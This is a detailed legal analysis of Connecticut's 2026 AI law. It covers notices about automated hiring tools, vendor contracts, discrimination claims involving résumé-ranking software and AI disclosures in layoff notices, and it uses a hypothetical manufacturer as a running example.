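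Section 10 requires an explanation of how the tool will assess data, which the employer gives before any score exists. This is harder to explain if the ranker runs on another company's language model and nobody can say exactly why one résumé scored 92 and another 85, but a general description of the method should still be enough. No court has yet had a reason to rule on this.

The vendor owes this information only if the tool was advertised, marketed, configured, contracted for, sold or licensed to materially influence employment-related decisions. According to LexBlog, this limit is particularly relevant to makers of multipurpose products. If a recruiter pastes résumés into a general chatbot that its maker never offered for hiring, the maker does not owe the employer this information. The employer must still give applicants a notice, and will have to write it from whatever the maker has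 published.

"Configured" is ambiguous because the Act does not specify who must do the configuring. If an employer's own settings counted, the employer could impose the duty on a chatbot maker without the maker's knowledge. LexBlog assumes that the vendor must do the configuring, which seems right, since most of the other words on the list describe how a vendor sells its product. An employer that wants certainty can name hiring as the intended use in the order form, so that the parties have "contracted for" it.

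### Trade secrets

Section 11 lets a vendor or an employer withhold trade secrets and other information that state or federal law protects. Whoever withholds information must tell the person who would otherwise have received it that it was withheld and on what basis. The Act adopts the definition in Connecticut's trade secret statute, which broadly covers information that has economic value because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The exact weights in PickList's formula might qualify, but its trade name could not, and the fact that it reads an applicant's work history is very unlikely to.

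If Elmfield doesn't share the weights, it must notify Brass City. It is less clear whether Brass City, which never had the weights, is "withholding" them from applicants. CBIA, whose summary mixes in terms from an earlier version of the bill, says the employer must still disclose that the weights are missing and the legal basis for omitting them. Doing so is safer and adds one sentence to the notice.

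CBIA also warns employers not to assume that a vendor's confidentiality clause excuses them from disclosing information. The clause is only a promise between two companies, and section 11 lets an employer leave information out only if it is a trade secret or another law protects it.

### When the vendor takes over the notices

A developer may "assume the deployer's duties" under sections 9 and 10 through a binding contract that clearly states which duties it assumes. Law firms disagree about whether the employer then remains responsible. LexBlog says employers remain ultimately responsible for ensuring that people get timely and complete information, while Constangy says an employer can transfer the responsibilities to its vendor.

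The statute's text favors Constangy's reading. Sections 9 and 10 each impose their duty "except as provided in" the subsection on these contracts, and that exception would have almost no effect if an employer stayed liable for everything its vendor had taken over. LexBlog's view has some support in ordinary contract law, where a debtor who gets someone else to take on a debt usually still owes it until the creditor agrees otherwise. But a legislature can depart from that rule, and Connecticut's seems to have done so here.

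If Elmfield takes on the written notice and then fails to send it, the attorney general should therefore pursue Elmfield. The attorney general can still pursue Brass City if the contract promises only "compliance assistance" or covers only one of the two notices. The same is true if Brass City signed with a reseller, because section 8 provides only for contracts with the developer. Brass City will have to cooperate in any case, since Elmfield can't know how many résumés the recruiter reads.

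Moore & Van Allen describe these contracts as a way for vendors to avoid sharing data about their tools, but the vendors would still have to put the same information into notices that every applicant can read. Evans and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that it remained to be seen whether vendors would volunteer for these duties as a selling point.

### Employers that alter a tool

The Act's definition of a developer includes anyone doing business in Connecticut who "intentionally and substantially modifies" an automated employment tool. The Act does not define "substantially". Mintz advised companies to determine whether they are deployers, developers or both.

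Brass City does not become a developer if its recruiter starts reading 60 résumés instead of 40, because PickList itself stays the same. Choosing from a menu of criteria that Elmfield provides is probably not enough either. If Brass City's engineers retrain PickList on the résumés of its best machine operators, the company very likely becomes a developer, because the tool will score people by a different standard. If PickList instead adjusts itself over time to the recruiter's clicks, the change might be just as large, but it is hard to call it intentional on Brass City's part.

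Developer status adds little while the company only uses the tool itself, because a developer's duty is to inform the deployer, and the company is both. The duty matters once the company gives the tool to someone else. For example, a parent company that retrains a ranker and gives it to three subsidiaries owes information to each of them, because each is a separate legal entity.

Retraining creates a practical problem even for a company that never shares its version. Elmfield's description of the scoring is no longer accurate, so Brass City has to write that part of the notice from its own records.

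### Tools already running before October 1, 2027

Sections 9 and 10 apply to an employer that "deploys" a tool on or after October 1, 2027, and section 7 defines deploying as putting the tool into use. Suppose Brass City switches on PickList in March 2027 and still ranks applicants with it in 2029. If a company deploys a tool only on the day it switches it on, Brass City will never owe a notice for PickList.

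*Connecticut's New AI Law*, a post by Boudjalis for the consulting firm DCI, takes the narrow view that the notice duties will apply to "newly deployed" tools. Holland & Knight and Seward & Kissel repeat the statute's word "deployed", and Ogletree Deakins paraphrases it as "puts into use". Both wordings leave the question open. Morrison Foerster refers to tools "developed and/or deployed" from October 1, 2026, but the Act attaches no date to development, so a ranker that a vendor built in 2024 can be covered.

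Others read the provision more broadly. Evans and colleagues apply the duties to any use on or after October 1, 2027, as does *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law*, from the personnel information service Brightmine. Proskauer describes the vendor's duty as covering tools "in use" from that date. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research wrote "uses" instead of "deploys" in an analysis dated the day after the Senate vote. These are all paraphrases, and a staff paraphrase is weak evidence of what legislators meant.

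The best argument for the narrow reading is that the drafters chose the ordinary word "use" in section 13, which refers to "the use of" an automated employment tool, but a different word for the notice duties.

The wording of Section 10 supports the opposite reading. It covers an employer that deploys a tool "to generate any output" for a decision about a particular employee or applicant. Each time Brass City runs PickList on a new group of applicants, it puts the tool into use for decisions about those people.

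The cure provision also supports the reading that the duties cover tools employers already use. The legislature let the attorney general forgive violations that occur up to the end of 2027, three months after the duties begin. If the duties covered only tools that employers started using during those months, there would be few violations to forgive.

The narrow reading would also create a permanent exemption that no provision mentions. Two people applying for similar jobs in 2029 would have different rights depending on when each employer installed its software. Employers would also have a reason to install it just before the deadline.

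The broad reading is better, although "put into use" gives an employer a reasonable defense. Relying on that defense would be riskier than giving the notice, which takes a few paragraphs on a form. The company would have to prove when it started using each feature, and the attorney general could argue that a major new version, or a first use for promotions, was a new deployment.

### The cure notice

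Section 12 allows the attorney general to send a violator a cure notice before suing, if he determines that the violation can be cured. The violator then has sixty days from receipt to cure it. The Act uses the word "may", and the law firm Ropes & Gray and several others call the notice discretionary. An employer could therefore be sued without receiving one, although Boudjalis writes that the attorney general must send it first.

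The cure option covers violations that occur on or before December 31, 2027. Section 12 took effect on October 1, 2026, but the notice duties don't begin until October 1, 2027, so the option will apply to notice violations only in the last 92 days of 2027. The deadline depends on when the violation occurs, so the attorney general could send a cure notice in March 2028 about an application from December 2027. An employer that failed to give notices from October 2027 through February 2028 could get a chance to cure the violations from the first three months, but not those from January and February.

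Some violations are also much easier to cure than others. Brass City could add a missing telephone number to its form in an afternoon. But if it never gave applicants the notice, it can't now give it before a decision it has already made. It might offer to notify the rejected applicants and consider them again, but by then someone else may have the job. The attorney general could reasonably conclude that no cure is possible, so the cure provision may be least useful to employers that gave no notice.

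### What lawyers advised putting into vendor contracts

The vendor's duty to supply information starts on October 1, 2027. King and Ray, ArentFox Schiff, and Boudjalis date it from October 1, 2026, but that is only when section 8 takes effect. An employer that asked its vendor in November 2026 for a list of data sources had to rely on its contract or the vendor's goodwill.

Advisers nonetheless told employers in the spring and summer of 2026 to start on their vendor contracts. Ropes & Gray suggested asking each vendor what documentation it would provide, whether it would take on the disclosures, and whether its tool interacts directly with employees or applicants. The main terms that advisers recommended securing or looking for were:

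| Contract term | Who advised it | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor supplies the information that the notices need | Mintz, ArentFox Schiff | The Act does not specify what vendors must furnish |
| Contract names who gives each notice | ArentFox Schiff, Fisher Phillips | A vendor takes over only the duties that the contract clearly sets out |
| Vendor tests for bias, corrects problems and allows audits | Schwartz | Test results may count as evidence in discrimination cases |
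| Vendor compensates the employer for certain losses | Seward & Kissel | A vendor's mistake could leave the employer facing a claim |

The term on supplying information is the most valuable. If Elmfield refuses to explain how PickList works, Brass City can't sue it under the Act, which bars private suits. Brass City can complain to the attorney general and wait, but its own duty to applicants continues in the meantime. If its contract includes the term, Brass City can demand the information or claim damages.

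The contract should also require the vendor to warn the employer before changing the data the tool uses or how it scores applicants. If a software update made Elmfield draw on public professional profiles, for example, the sample notice's sentence "It uses no other source" would be false on every application form.

Employers on long contracts had reason to start a year ahead. A company that renewed a two-year license in November 2026 without these terms will still be bound by that license when the notices fall due, and may have little to offer the vendor in exchange for adding the terms. Schwartz recommended planning backward from October 1, 2027, and leaving time to test the notices on employees and candidates first.

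## Discrimination claims when software helped decide

Suppose a woman applies to Brass City for a machine operator's job in November 2026. PickList gives her application a score of 61, and the recruiter, who reads only the 40 highest-scoring applications, never opens it. Brass City does not have to notify applicants about the software for almost another year, but she can still file a discrimination complaint, and sections 13 and 14 of the Act already apply to her complaint.

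Sections 13 and 14 of SB 5 amend Connecticut's Fair Employment Practices Act, the state's employment discrimination law. Section 13 covers race, age, sex, disability and many other traits, and section 14 covers sexual orientation and civil union status. Under the text enacted by the Connecticut General Assembly, an employer's use of an automated employment tool "shall not be a defense" to a complaint. Both sections also let the state's human rights commission or a court consider evidence of anti-bias testing or similar efforts, including the quality, efficacy, recency and scope of the testing, its results, and the response to them.

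### What employers can no longer argue

Even before the Act, an employer that blamed its software for a rejection had a weak argument. In a February 2026 memorandum, the attorney general explained that existing anti-discrimination laws apply to automated decisions, according to the law firm Sheppard's *Connecticut AG Issues Memorandum on Application of Existing Laws to AI*. CBIA, which opposed the bill's employment provisions, similarly testified that state law already protected employees, as recorded in the *Joint Favorable Report* (2026) of the Connecticut General Assembly's General Law Committee.

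Brass City can still defend the reason behind the score. If the job posting required a forklift license and the applicant had none, the company can rely on that, just as it could if a clerk had read her form. But it has to know that the missing license produced her score of 61. It may need Elmfield's records to find that out, and the Act doesn't yet require Elmfield to share them.

The new rule covers complaints against employers. The legislature did not add it to the separate subdivision of the same statute that prohibits discrimination by employment agencies. Nothing in the statute ever gave a staffing agency the defense of blaming its software, though an agency might argue from this omission that it can still do so.

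### Which employers the law covers

The Connecticut General Assembly's current code applies the fair employment law to any employer with at least one employee, including the state and its towns. The threshold was three employees until October 2022. The law firm Day Pitney (2023) concluded that the law now covers an out-of-state company with a single employee working remotely from Connecticut.

Sections 13 and 14 use the Act's definition of an automated employment tool but not its definition of a deployer, so a complainant doesn't have to show that the employer was "doing business in the state". An Ohio retailer with one remote worker in Hartford may be able to reasonably argue that it doesn't have to notify her about its software, but still have to answer her discrimination complaint.

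### How a complaint proceeds

The applicant files her complaint with the Connecticut Commission on Human Rights and Opportunities, which enforces the state's fair employment law. The main stages below come from the Commission's *How does the Commission process a discrimination complaint?*, and the deadline to serve the employer comes from the law firm Shipman & Goodwin.

| Stage | Usual time limit | What happens |
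|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 300 days from the alleged discrimination | The applicant files a sworn complaint |
| Service | 15 days from filing | The commission sends the complaint to the employer |
| Answer | 30 days | The employer responds under oath; if it doesn't, the commission may send the case straight to a hearing on remedies |
| Case assessment | 60 days from the answer | The commission dismisses complaints that have no reasonable prospect of success |
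| Mediation | None given | Both sides must attend, but the mediator can't impose a settlement |
| Investigation | Draft finding within 190 days of the assessment, plus up to two three-month extensions | An investigator gathers documents and testimony and decides whether there is reasonable cause to believe that discrimination occurred |
| Hearing | Decision within 90 days of the hearing's end | If there is reasonable cause and no settlement, a human rights referee decides the case |

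A successful complainant can receive back pay, lost benefits or the job itself. Once a complaint has been pending for 180 days, the complainant can ask for a release that lets her leave this process and sue in court. According to Justia's *2024 Connecticut General Statutes* (2024), the commission must also issue a release if it dismisses the complaint at the case assessment.

The commission often misses its deadlines. State auditors reviewed 20 of its discrimination cases and found that it served 19 complaints late, by a median of 26 days, as Shipman & Goodwin reported. In 15 of the cases, the investigator missed the deadline for deciding whether there was reasonable cause. A complaint filed in November 2026 could easily reach 2028 without a hearing, so employers may wait a long time for the first decision that interprets section 13.

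If Brass City rejected the woman on November 16, 2026, her 300 days to file a complaint end on September 12, 2027, before any employer has to disclose its software. She may never learn that a program ranked her. The committee version of the bill would have made an employer's failure to disclose the software a discriminatory practice in itself. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research noted that this would have let people complain to the commission about missing notices. The legislature dropped that provision, which left enforcement of the notices to the attorney general.

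### Intent and effect

There are two main kinds of discrimination claim. In one, disparate treatment, the complainant argues that the employer treated her worse because of a protected trait. She would have such a claim if Brass City's staff had set PickList to mark down anyone who mentioned maternity leave.

In a disparate impact claim, the complainant argues that a neutral practice puts one group at a disadvantage without enough justification. PickList might subtract points for every year out of work. If more of the women than the men had taken time off to raise children, the women would score lower on average, although nobody at Brass City or Elmfield intended it. Under the federal approach, the employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Even if the employer shows this, the complainant can win by identifying an alternative that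 would serve the employer's needs with less disparity.

Evans and colleagues think that section 13 largely concerns disparate impact. An employer could object that the legislature considered covering disparate impact and rejected it. The committee version prohibited using software in a way that "has the effect" of causing discrimination, but the Act omits those words.

The objection is probably wrong. According to notes on court decisions in the Connecticut General Assembly's code, state courts may look to federal precedent in these cases, and the US Supreme Court has recognized disparate impact claims since *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971. The Connecticut Supreme Court listed disparate impact among the theories of employment discrimination in *Levy v. Commission on Human Rights and Opportunities* in 1996. The legislature did not need to create liability that already existed. Anti-bias testing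 also mostly measures outcomes, so the testing provision would have little purpose if only intent counted.

State law has become more important for these claims since April 2025, when the president ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact enforcement a low priority. The executive order did not change Connecticut law.

### A selection-rate example

In 1978, federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb for spotting disparate impact, in the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*. They generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of disparate impact if it is less than 80 percent of the rate for the group with the highest rate.

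Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply to Brass City, and the 40 applications that the recruiter reads come from 30 men and 10 women:

- Men's selection rate: 30 ÷ 200 = 15 percent
- Women's selection rate: 10 ÷ 100 = 10 percent
- Ratio: 10 ÷ 15 = 0.67

PickList fails the test because the ratio is below 0.80, but the numbers are small. If two more women had made the top 40 in place of two men, the rates would have been 12 and 14 percent, and PickList would have passed with a ratio of 0.86. If sex had no connection with the scores, a gap at least as large as the original would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

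The same rates across ten such postings, with 2,000 men and 1,000 women in total, would be much stronger evidence of a disparity, because chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand times. A tool can also pass the four-fifths rule and still have a real disparity. If a large company advances 50 percent of 2,000 men and 45 percent of 2,000 women, the ratio of 0.90 passes, but chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap. The guidelines allow for both situations, and K&L Gates advises employers to look for statistically significant disparities.

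Failing the test doesn't prove illegal discrimination, because Brass City may be able to justify the criteria behind the scores. It also doesn't explain why this applicant got a 61. Passing doesn't rule out disparate treatment of a particular person. Comparing men and women also doesn't measure differences by age or disability.

Brass City should measure the rates at the point where PickList eliminates people because of the US Supreme Court's decision in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). Connecticut had used a written test to decide which state employees could compete for promotion to supervisor. Black candidates passed at about 68 percent of the white rate, but the state then promoted a larger share of the Black candidates than of the white ones. The Court held that the final promotion figures were not a defense to a discrimination claim over the test. Brass City therefore couldn't defend PickList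 merely by showing that it hired equal shares of men and women from the 40 applications.

Age bias is harder to test for. The fair employment law generally bars employers from asking for an applicant's age or graduation dates on an initial application, so Brass City's forms won't include the ages it needs. It could instead run PickList on invented résumés that differ only in details suggesting age.

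### How much testing helps

The Act doesn't require employers to test for bias. According to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research, Senate Bill 435, a labor bill from the same session, would have required bias audits and a link to the latest audit summary in the notice to applicants.

Descriptions of what testing does for an employer vary widely. LexBlog and Boudjalis, whose firm sells bias audits, call it a mitigating factor. Fisher Phillips calls it a "meaningful incentive" but not a safe harbor, and CBIA warns in *Senate Passes Sweeping AI Mandates* that it does not eliminate liability. Two other descriptions do not fit the Act. The Connecticut General Assembly's General Law Committee described testing as "a defense against discrimination claims" in the committee version, and NECTA, a telecommunications trade group, complained that the bill made testing mandatory.

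Evidence of testing may affect whether an employer is found liable as well as the remedy, although the term "mitigating factor" could suggest that it affects only the remedy. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research wrote that the commission or court may consider testing when it determines whether discrimination occurred, and Littler also connects testing with deciding liability. The Act does not limit the evidence to either stage. It also does not guarantee the employer any benefit, because "may consider" allows the commission to give a test no weight.

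How much a test helps probably depends on the claim. In a disparate treatment case, careful testing suggests that the employer was trying to avoid bias. In a disparate impact case, good intentions are not a defense, so what the test found matters more. A sound test might show no disparity, or show that Brass City tried other scoring methods and found none that worked as well while disadvantaging women less.

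Proskauer suggests employers could use products the developer has already tested. This is cheaper, but Elmfield's test may combine results from hundreds of customers, few of whom hire machine operators or read only 40 applications. It may also predate the current version of PickList. Because the Act refers to scope and recency, a complainant would have an obvious basis for challenging such a test. A test using Brass City's own applicants and cutoff would carry more weight.

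### Bad results and no results

Testing can also hurt an employer. Suppose Brass City had found the gap between men and women in September 2026 and done nothing. The applicant's lawyer could use the company's own figures as evidence of disparate impact, and the Act expressly allows the commission to consider how a company responded to test results. Knowing about a disparity is not the same as intending it, but a company that knew and did nothing will find it harder to show that it acted in good faith.

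A better response would be to find which criterion caused the gap, check whether it predicts good work, then remove or replace it and test again. Brass City should do this before it ranks the next group. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates did much better than Black candidates. The US Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked a strong basis in evidence for believing that it would otherwise face disparate impact liability. Brass City also can't add points to every woman's score, because federal law forbids employers to adjust test scores by sex or race.

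An employer might conclude that it is safer not to test. The committee version would have discouraged this by requiring the commission or court to consider any evidence, "or lack of evidence", of testing. K&L Gates quoted that phrase in a May 2026 alert that called bias review "a practical necessity". The Act omits the phrase and says only that the commission or court "may" consider evidence of testing, so an employer that never tested is in a better position than the alert suggests.

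Without testing, Brass City is still not in a good position, because the commission's investigator can request the applicant records and calculate the selection rates without its help. Brass City would then see the disparity for the first time in the middle of a case. Testing is the better choice for an employer willing to change its software in response, but for one that isn't, a test may do little except create evidence for the other side.

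### Keeping test results confidential

Having a lawyer commission the test might avoid part of this problem. Proskauer recommends preparing for the Act "ideally with the assistance of counsel", although its alert doesn't discuss privilege. Attorney-client privilege generally protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, so it might cover a consultant's analysis that Brass City's lawyer needed to advise the company. It doesn't protect the underlying facts, such as who applied, what they scored and whose applications the recruiter read.

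Brass City also can't ask the commission to give it credit for a test while keeping the results privileged. If it discloses a favorable part, it may lose the privilege over related material. Both parties have the right to review the evidence in the commission's file, so the applicant could read whatever Brass City submits.

Brass City could run two tests. Its lawyer could commission a confidential one to find problems, and after fixing them, the company could commission a second that it intends to disclose. Some risk would remain because the applicant could argue that the second test can't be understood without the first. Before either test begins, the company should decide which one it is prepared to disclose.

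### When the vendor is the employer's agent

The fair employment law prohibits discrimination "by the employer or the employer's agent". If Elmfield's software rejects applicants on Brass City's behalf, that phrase helps them hold Brass City responsible. CBIA warns that an employer may be responsible for the output of a third party's platform. A contract under section 8 of the Act doesn't change this, because it can transfer only the notice duties.

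It is less certain whether the applicant can also pursue Elmfield. The best-known case is *Mobley v. Workday*, in a federal court in California. Derek Mobley, who had applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring platform, alleged that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. In July 2024 the judge allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting candidates. In May 2025 she let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants as well. She did not decide in either ruling whether Workday had discriminated.

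The agent theory may not transfer easily to Connecticut. The federal statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agent, so an agent can be liable as if it were the employer. Connecticut's definition doesn't mention agents. They appear instead in the prohibition, as one way an employer might discriminate. On the most natural reading, the prohibition makes Brass City liable for what Elmfield does but doesn't make Elmfield liable too.

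An applicant could also try to sue the software vendor as an employment agency. Connecticut prohibits discrimination by employment agencies, which it defines as anyone who undertakes "to procure employees or opportunities to work". That definition fits recruiters, who find candidates, better than it fits a company whose software ranks people who have already applied, and the judge in the Workday case rejected a similar claim under federal law.

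The more promising route is the ban on aiding or abetting discrimination, which applies to any person, "whether an employer or an employee or not". Selling a ranker that turns out to be biased may not be enough, since aiding usually implies some knowledge of what the other party is doing. The claim would be much stronger if Elmfield's tests had shown that PickList marked women down and Elmfield had kept selling it unchanged.

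## Layoff notices that must say whether AI was involved

Since October 1, 2026, section 26 of the Act has required employers that send the Connecticut Labor Department a WARN notice to disclose whether the layoffs are "related to" their use of AI "or another technological change". This applies even to employers that have never used an automated employment tool.

### Which layoffs need a WARN notice

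The federal WARN Act applies to employers with 100 or more full-time workers. The Connecticut Department of Labor's *WARN* page explains that these employers must give sixty days' notice if, within 30 days, they:

- close a facility or an operating unit, costing 50 or more full-time workers their jobs;
- lay off 50 to 499 full-time workers who make up at least 33 percent of the workforce at one site; or
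- lay off 500 or more full-time workers at one site.

The employer must notify the state Labor Department, the local chief elected official, and the workers' union or, if they have none, each worker.

Suppose Brass City has 150 full-time workers, all at one plant, and plans to lay off 60 in one month. That is 40 percent of the plant, so it must give notice. If the plant had 200 workers, the same layoff would be 30 percent and would not require notice unless the 60 made up a whole operating unit. Several smaller layoffs within 90 days can also together require notice, unless they have separate causes. But a company that replaces ten clerks with software every quarter stays below the thresholds, so section 26 does not apply to it.

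A notice can cover very few people in Connecticut. LayoffTracker's *Connecticut layoffs in 2026* (2026), a list drawn from state records, includes a notice from the outsourcing company Conduent about two remote workers. Section 26 applies to "each employer" that serves a notice on the department under the federal law, whether or not the employer does business in the state. A company that serves such a notice for just two remote workers must therefore also say whether AI was involved.

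### Notices served on September 29 and October 2

Whether an employer must make the disclosure depends on when it serves the notice. If Brass City served notice on September 29, 2026, it could begin the layoffs on November 28 without disclosing anything about AI, because section 26 was not yet in force. If it waited until October 2, it could begin the layoffs on December 1 and had to say whether AI was involved. An employer that settled its plans in August could lawfully avoid the disclosure by sending its notice a few days early.

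The department accepts notices by email or post. If Brass City mailed its notice on September 29 and the department received it on October 2, it is unclear whether the new rule would apply, because section 26 does not define service. Postponing the layoffs could also bring an employer that gave notice earlier under the rule, because federal regulations generally require a further notice. If Brass City postponed its layoffs in November, it would again be serving written notice under the federal law, so it should probably answer the question about AI then.

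### How closely AI must be connected to the layoffs

Nixon Peabody's *Connecticut’s new AI legislation* (2026) and *Connecticut Enacts New AI Law* (2026), from Proskauer's employment blog Law and the Workplace, use the statute's word "related". Others paraphrase it differently. Brightmine describes the question as whether the layoffs are "the result of" AI or another technological change. Workforce Bulletin describes it as whether the technology was "a contributing factor", an easier test to meet.

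The difference matters when a layoff has several causes. Suppose 35 of Brass City's 60 workers are inspectors whose work an AI camera system now does, and the other 25 are machine operators who have too few orders to fill. Brass City might argue that the layoffs as a whole are not "the result of" AI, but it could hardly deny that AI contributed to them.

Workforce Bulletin's version is closer to the statute. Section 7 sets a much stricter test for employment tools, that their output must meaningfully alter a decision, and the legislature did not repeat that test in section 26. Brass City should answer yes. Section 26 treats the layoffs in a notice as a group, so one answer covers all 60 people, but the company can add an explanation of the split.

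The disclosure requirement has to have some limit. In a 1995 case about a federal benefits law, the US Supreme Court warned that the words "relate to", read as broadly as possible, would never stop applying. An employer that used a chatbot to draft its layoff letters has used AI in connection with the layoffs, but it would be silly to count that. A sensible test is whether the technology contributed to the decision to cut the jobs.

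**Cuts that pay for AI.** A software company might dismiss 120 support staff and spend the savings on computing power for AI, even though no AI system takes over their work. The company could argue that section 26 covers only its "use" of AI, and that every cost cut frees money for something. That argument is reasonable if the company cut costs generally and later raised its AI budget along with other budgets. But if board papers show that it eliminated the jobs to pay for AI it was going to use, the argument is weak, and it is safer to say in the notice that AI was involved.

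A hiring freeze after automation needs no disclosure by itself, because nobody loses a job and there is no WARN notice. But suppose an insurer automates claims handling in January, stops hiring for the claims team, and closes the team in November after resignations have shrunk it from 140 people to 70. The insurer should still disclose that AI was involved in the layoffs, even though it automated the work ten months earlier. Its notice will cover only the last 70 people, so the department will have no record of the 70 jobs lost through resignations.

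The notice may also have to disclose that an employer used AI to choose whom to lay off. Workforce Bulletin points out that the disclosure is "not limited to" this use, which implies that it counts, and section 26 can be read that way. But if Brass City used a ranking program to pick the 25 operators, answering only "yes" would suggest that software had taken over their work, so it would do better to explain that the program was used to select them.

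### Ordinary software and other companies' technology

An employer does not have to decide whether a system meets the Act's definition of AI, because the question also covers "another technological change". That can include a payroll program with no AI in it, a welding robot or self-checkout machines. This makes the question easier to answer, but the answers are less useful because a yes without further detail does not show whether the technology was AI.

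The phrase "the employer's use of artificial intelligence or another technological change" is also unclear about whose technological change counts. Suppose a call center in New Britain that never used AI closes because its only client has replaced it with a chatbot. If "the employer's use of" applies to both AI and technological change, the call center can answer no. But people don't normally speak of "using" a technological change, so the phrase reads more naturally as covering the employer's own use of AI and any other technological change, whoever made it. On that reading, the call center should answer yes.

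An employer that lays off workers after losing a client may not know why the client left. *100 workers at Bradley International Airport to be laid off in August* (Karashik, 2026) reported on a layoff notice from G2 Secure Staff, which was going to stop providing ground handling for Delta. Nothing in that explanation suggests that technology was involved. If G2 had served the same notice in October, it could presumably have said that AI was not involved, unless it knew that Delta was automating the work.

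### The missing form

Employers must make the disclosure "in a form and manner prescribed by the Labor Commissioner", but the Act sets no deadline for the commissioner to do so. In her testimony as labor commissioner, *March 4, 2026 General Law Committee, SB 5*, Bartolomeo (2026) asked for more discussion with legislators to ensure the disclosure would not add to her department's costs.

On November 27, eight weeks after the duty began, the Connecticut Department of Labor's *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act (WARN)* page did not mention AI or offer a form for the disclosure. It listed the same details for employers to provide as it had a year earlier: the site, the dates, the number of workers and the people to contact. According to the page, the department had moved its WARN database to a new platform, and the commissioner may have given instructions there or directly to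 employers. But anyone relying on the public page on October 1 almost certainly had no form.

An employer would take a risk by arguing that the duty has not started because there is no form to follow. Section 26 says employers "shall disclose", and the commissioner's power concerns only how they do it.

Adding a few sentences to the notice is an easy solution. The law firm Paul Hastings describes the disclosure as additional information in the WARN notice itself, which fits the department's practice of accepting a signed letter on company letterhead. Brass City could write:

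> **Disclosure under section 26 of Public Act 26-15**
>
> These layoffs are related in part to our use of artificial intelligence. We are laying off 35 inspectors because a camera system now does their work, and 25 other workers because orders have fallen.

Section 26 requires this disclosure only to the department. Brass City could send it to the department separately and leave it out of the letters to its workers and the mayor. But the department posts a public list of WARN notices and journalists report on them, so the company should assume that its workers will find out.

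### The risks of answering yes or no

Section 26 has no penalty of its own, so an employer that ignores it faces little direct legal risk. Under federal law, an employer that fails to give a required WARN notice can owe each worker up to sixty days' pay and benefits. But federal law does not require the AI disclosure, so leaving it out should not by itself make the federal notice defective.

Connecticut makes it a crime to deliberately mislead a public official with a false written statement, but only if the person makes the statement under oath or on an official form that warns of punishment. An ordinary letter has no such warning. If the commissioner issues a form that includes the warning, an employer that lies on it about whether AI was involved could be committing a crime.

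For most employers, the larger risk is contradicting themselves. Workforce Bulletin advises companies planning layoffs to consider the reasons for them and make the appropriate disclosure. Companies should also check that the disclosure is consistent with what they have already told other people.

Suppose Brass City's parent company told investors in August that camera inspection would save $3 million a year in wages. If Brass City answers no in October, a shareholder's lawyer can compare the two statements. The conflict would suggest that one of them was wrong, but proving securities fraud also requires showing that the false statement mattered to investors and that the company knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth.

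Answering yes also creates risks for Brass City. If managers told the inspectors in spring that the cameras would only help them, the disclosure will look like an admission that this was untrue. A union could use the disclosure when bargaining over severance or retraining. The disclosure also commits the company to an explanation for the layoffs. If an older inspector later brings an age discrimination complaint, the company will find it harder to argue that it chose her because of poor performance.

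A company with falling sales might be tempted to exaggerate AI's role in layoffs so it can tell investors that AI has made it more efficient, and "related to" is loose enough to make a doubtful claim hard to disprove. But the US Securities and Exchange Commission has already penalized investment advisers for overstating their use of AI. A company should therefore write down the actual reasons for the layoffs before it serves the notice, and check its answer against its earnings calls, board papers and messages to staff.

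### What employers have disclosed so far

Nobody seems to have published a count of the Connecticut answers. In a December 3 Newsweek article, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, Giella (2026) compared Connecticut, New York and California but gave results only for New York. Section 26 does not require the Labor Department to publish or count the answers.

There may be very few notices to count. LayoffTracker listed 16 in Connecticut, covering 2,741 workers, for the year to about mid-July 2026. At that rate, employers would have filed around five in October and November combined. Cheshire alone accounted for 993 of the workers, so one large employer's answer about AI could greatly change the totals. The answers will probably need to accumulate for a year or more before they show anything about AI and jobs in the state.

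Companies nationwide appear willing to blame AI publicly for job cuts. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 142,393 announced job cuts that employers attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, Giella reported. That was 21 percent of all announced cuts, and more than two and a half times the 54,694 in the same period of 2025. The firm noted that after three quiet months, consumer products makers and insurers, as well as technology companies, were citing AI in November, and insurance is a major industry in Connecticut.

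These numbers depend on what companies choose to announce. They don't show that AI could do the work, or that the companies would have kept the workers if not for AI.

### New York's question

In March 2025, New York began asking employers about "technological innovation or automation" on its form for layoff notices. According to *New York requires companies to disclose AI role in mass layoffs*, the requirement applies to businesses with at least 50 employees, and none had reported AI or automation as a cause by February 2026.

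Giella also reported that no New York notice had cited AI. She described the period as "the year since" the change, but 21 months had passed, so her figure may not include the most recent notices.

It is hard to believe that AI played no part in any large layoff in New York. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella interviewed, pointed to the lack of clear guidance about what counts and whether employers must answer the question. Until they have that guidance, he said, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox." Companies may also prefer to give a general reason such as restructuring, and many cuts are too small or gradual to require a notice.

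Connecticut has a better chance than New York of getting useful answers, because a statute requires employers to answer whether or not AI was involved, and the words "related to" cover partial causes. But the law has no penalty and, apparently, no form or guidance, so it could easily repeat New York's result. A bill in Congress from Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley would require companies to report AI-related layoffs to the federal Labor Department, which would compile a public report.

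### California's SB 951

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 951 on September 30, 2026, the day before Connecticut's disclosure requirement took effect. According to a California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version, policymakers lacked reliable data on how AI contributes to layoffs and hiring freezes. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because of compliance costs and possible penalties.

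The three states ask different questions:

| | Connecticut | New York | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | October 1, 2026 | March 2025 | Probably January 1, 2027 |
| Size of employer | 100 or more full-time workers | 50 or more employees | 75 or more people at the establishment |
| Required connection | Layoffs "related to" AI or another technological change | Technological innovation or automation played a role | AI or automation that replaces jobs caused the layoffs "in whole or in substantial part" |
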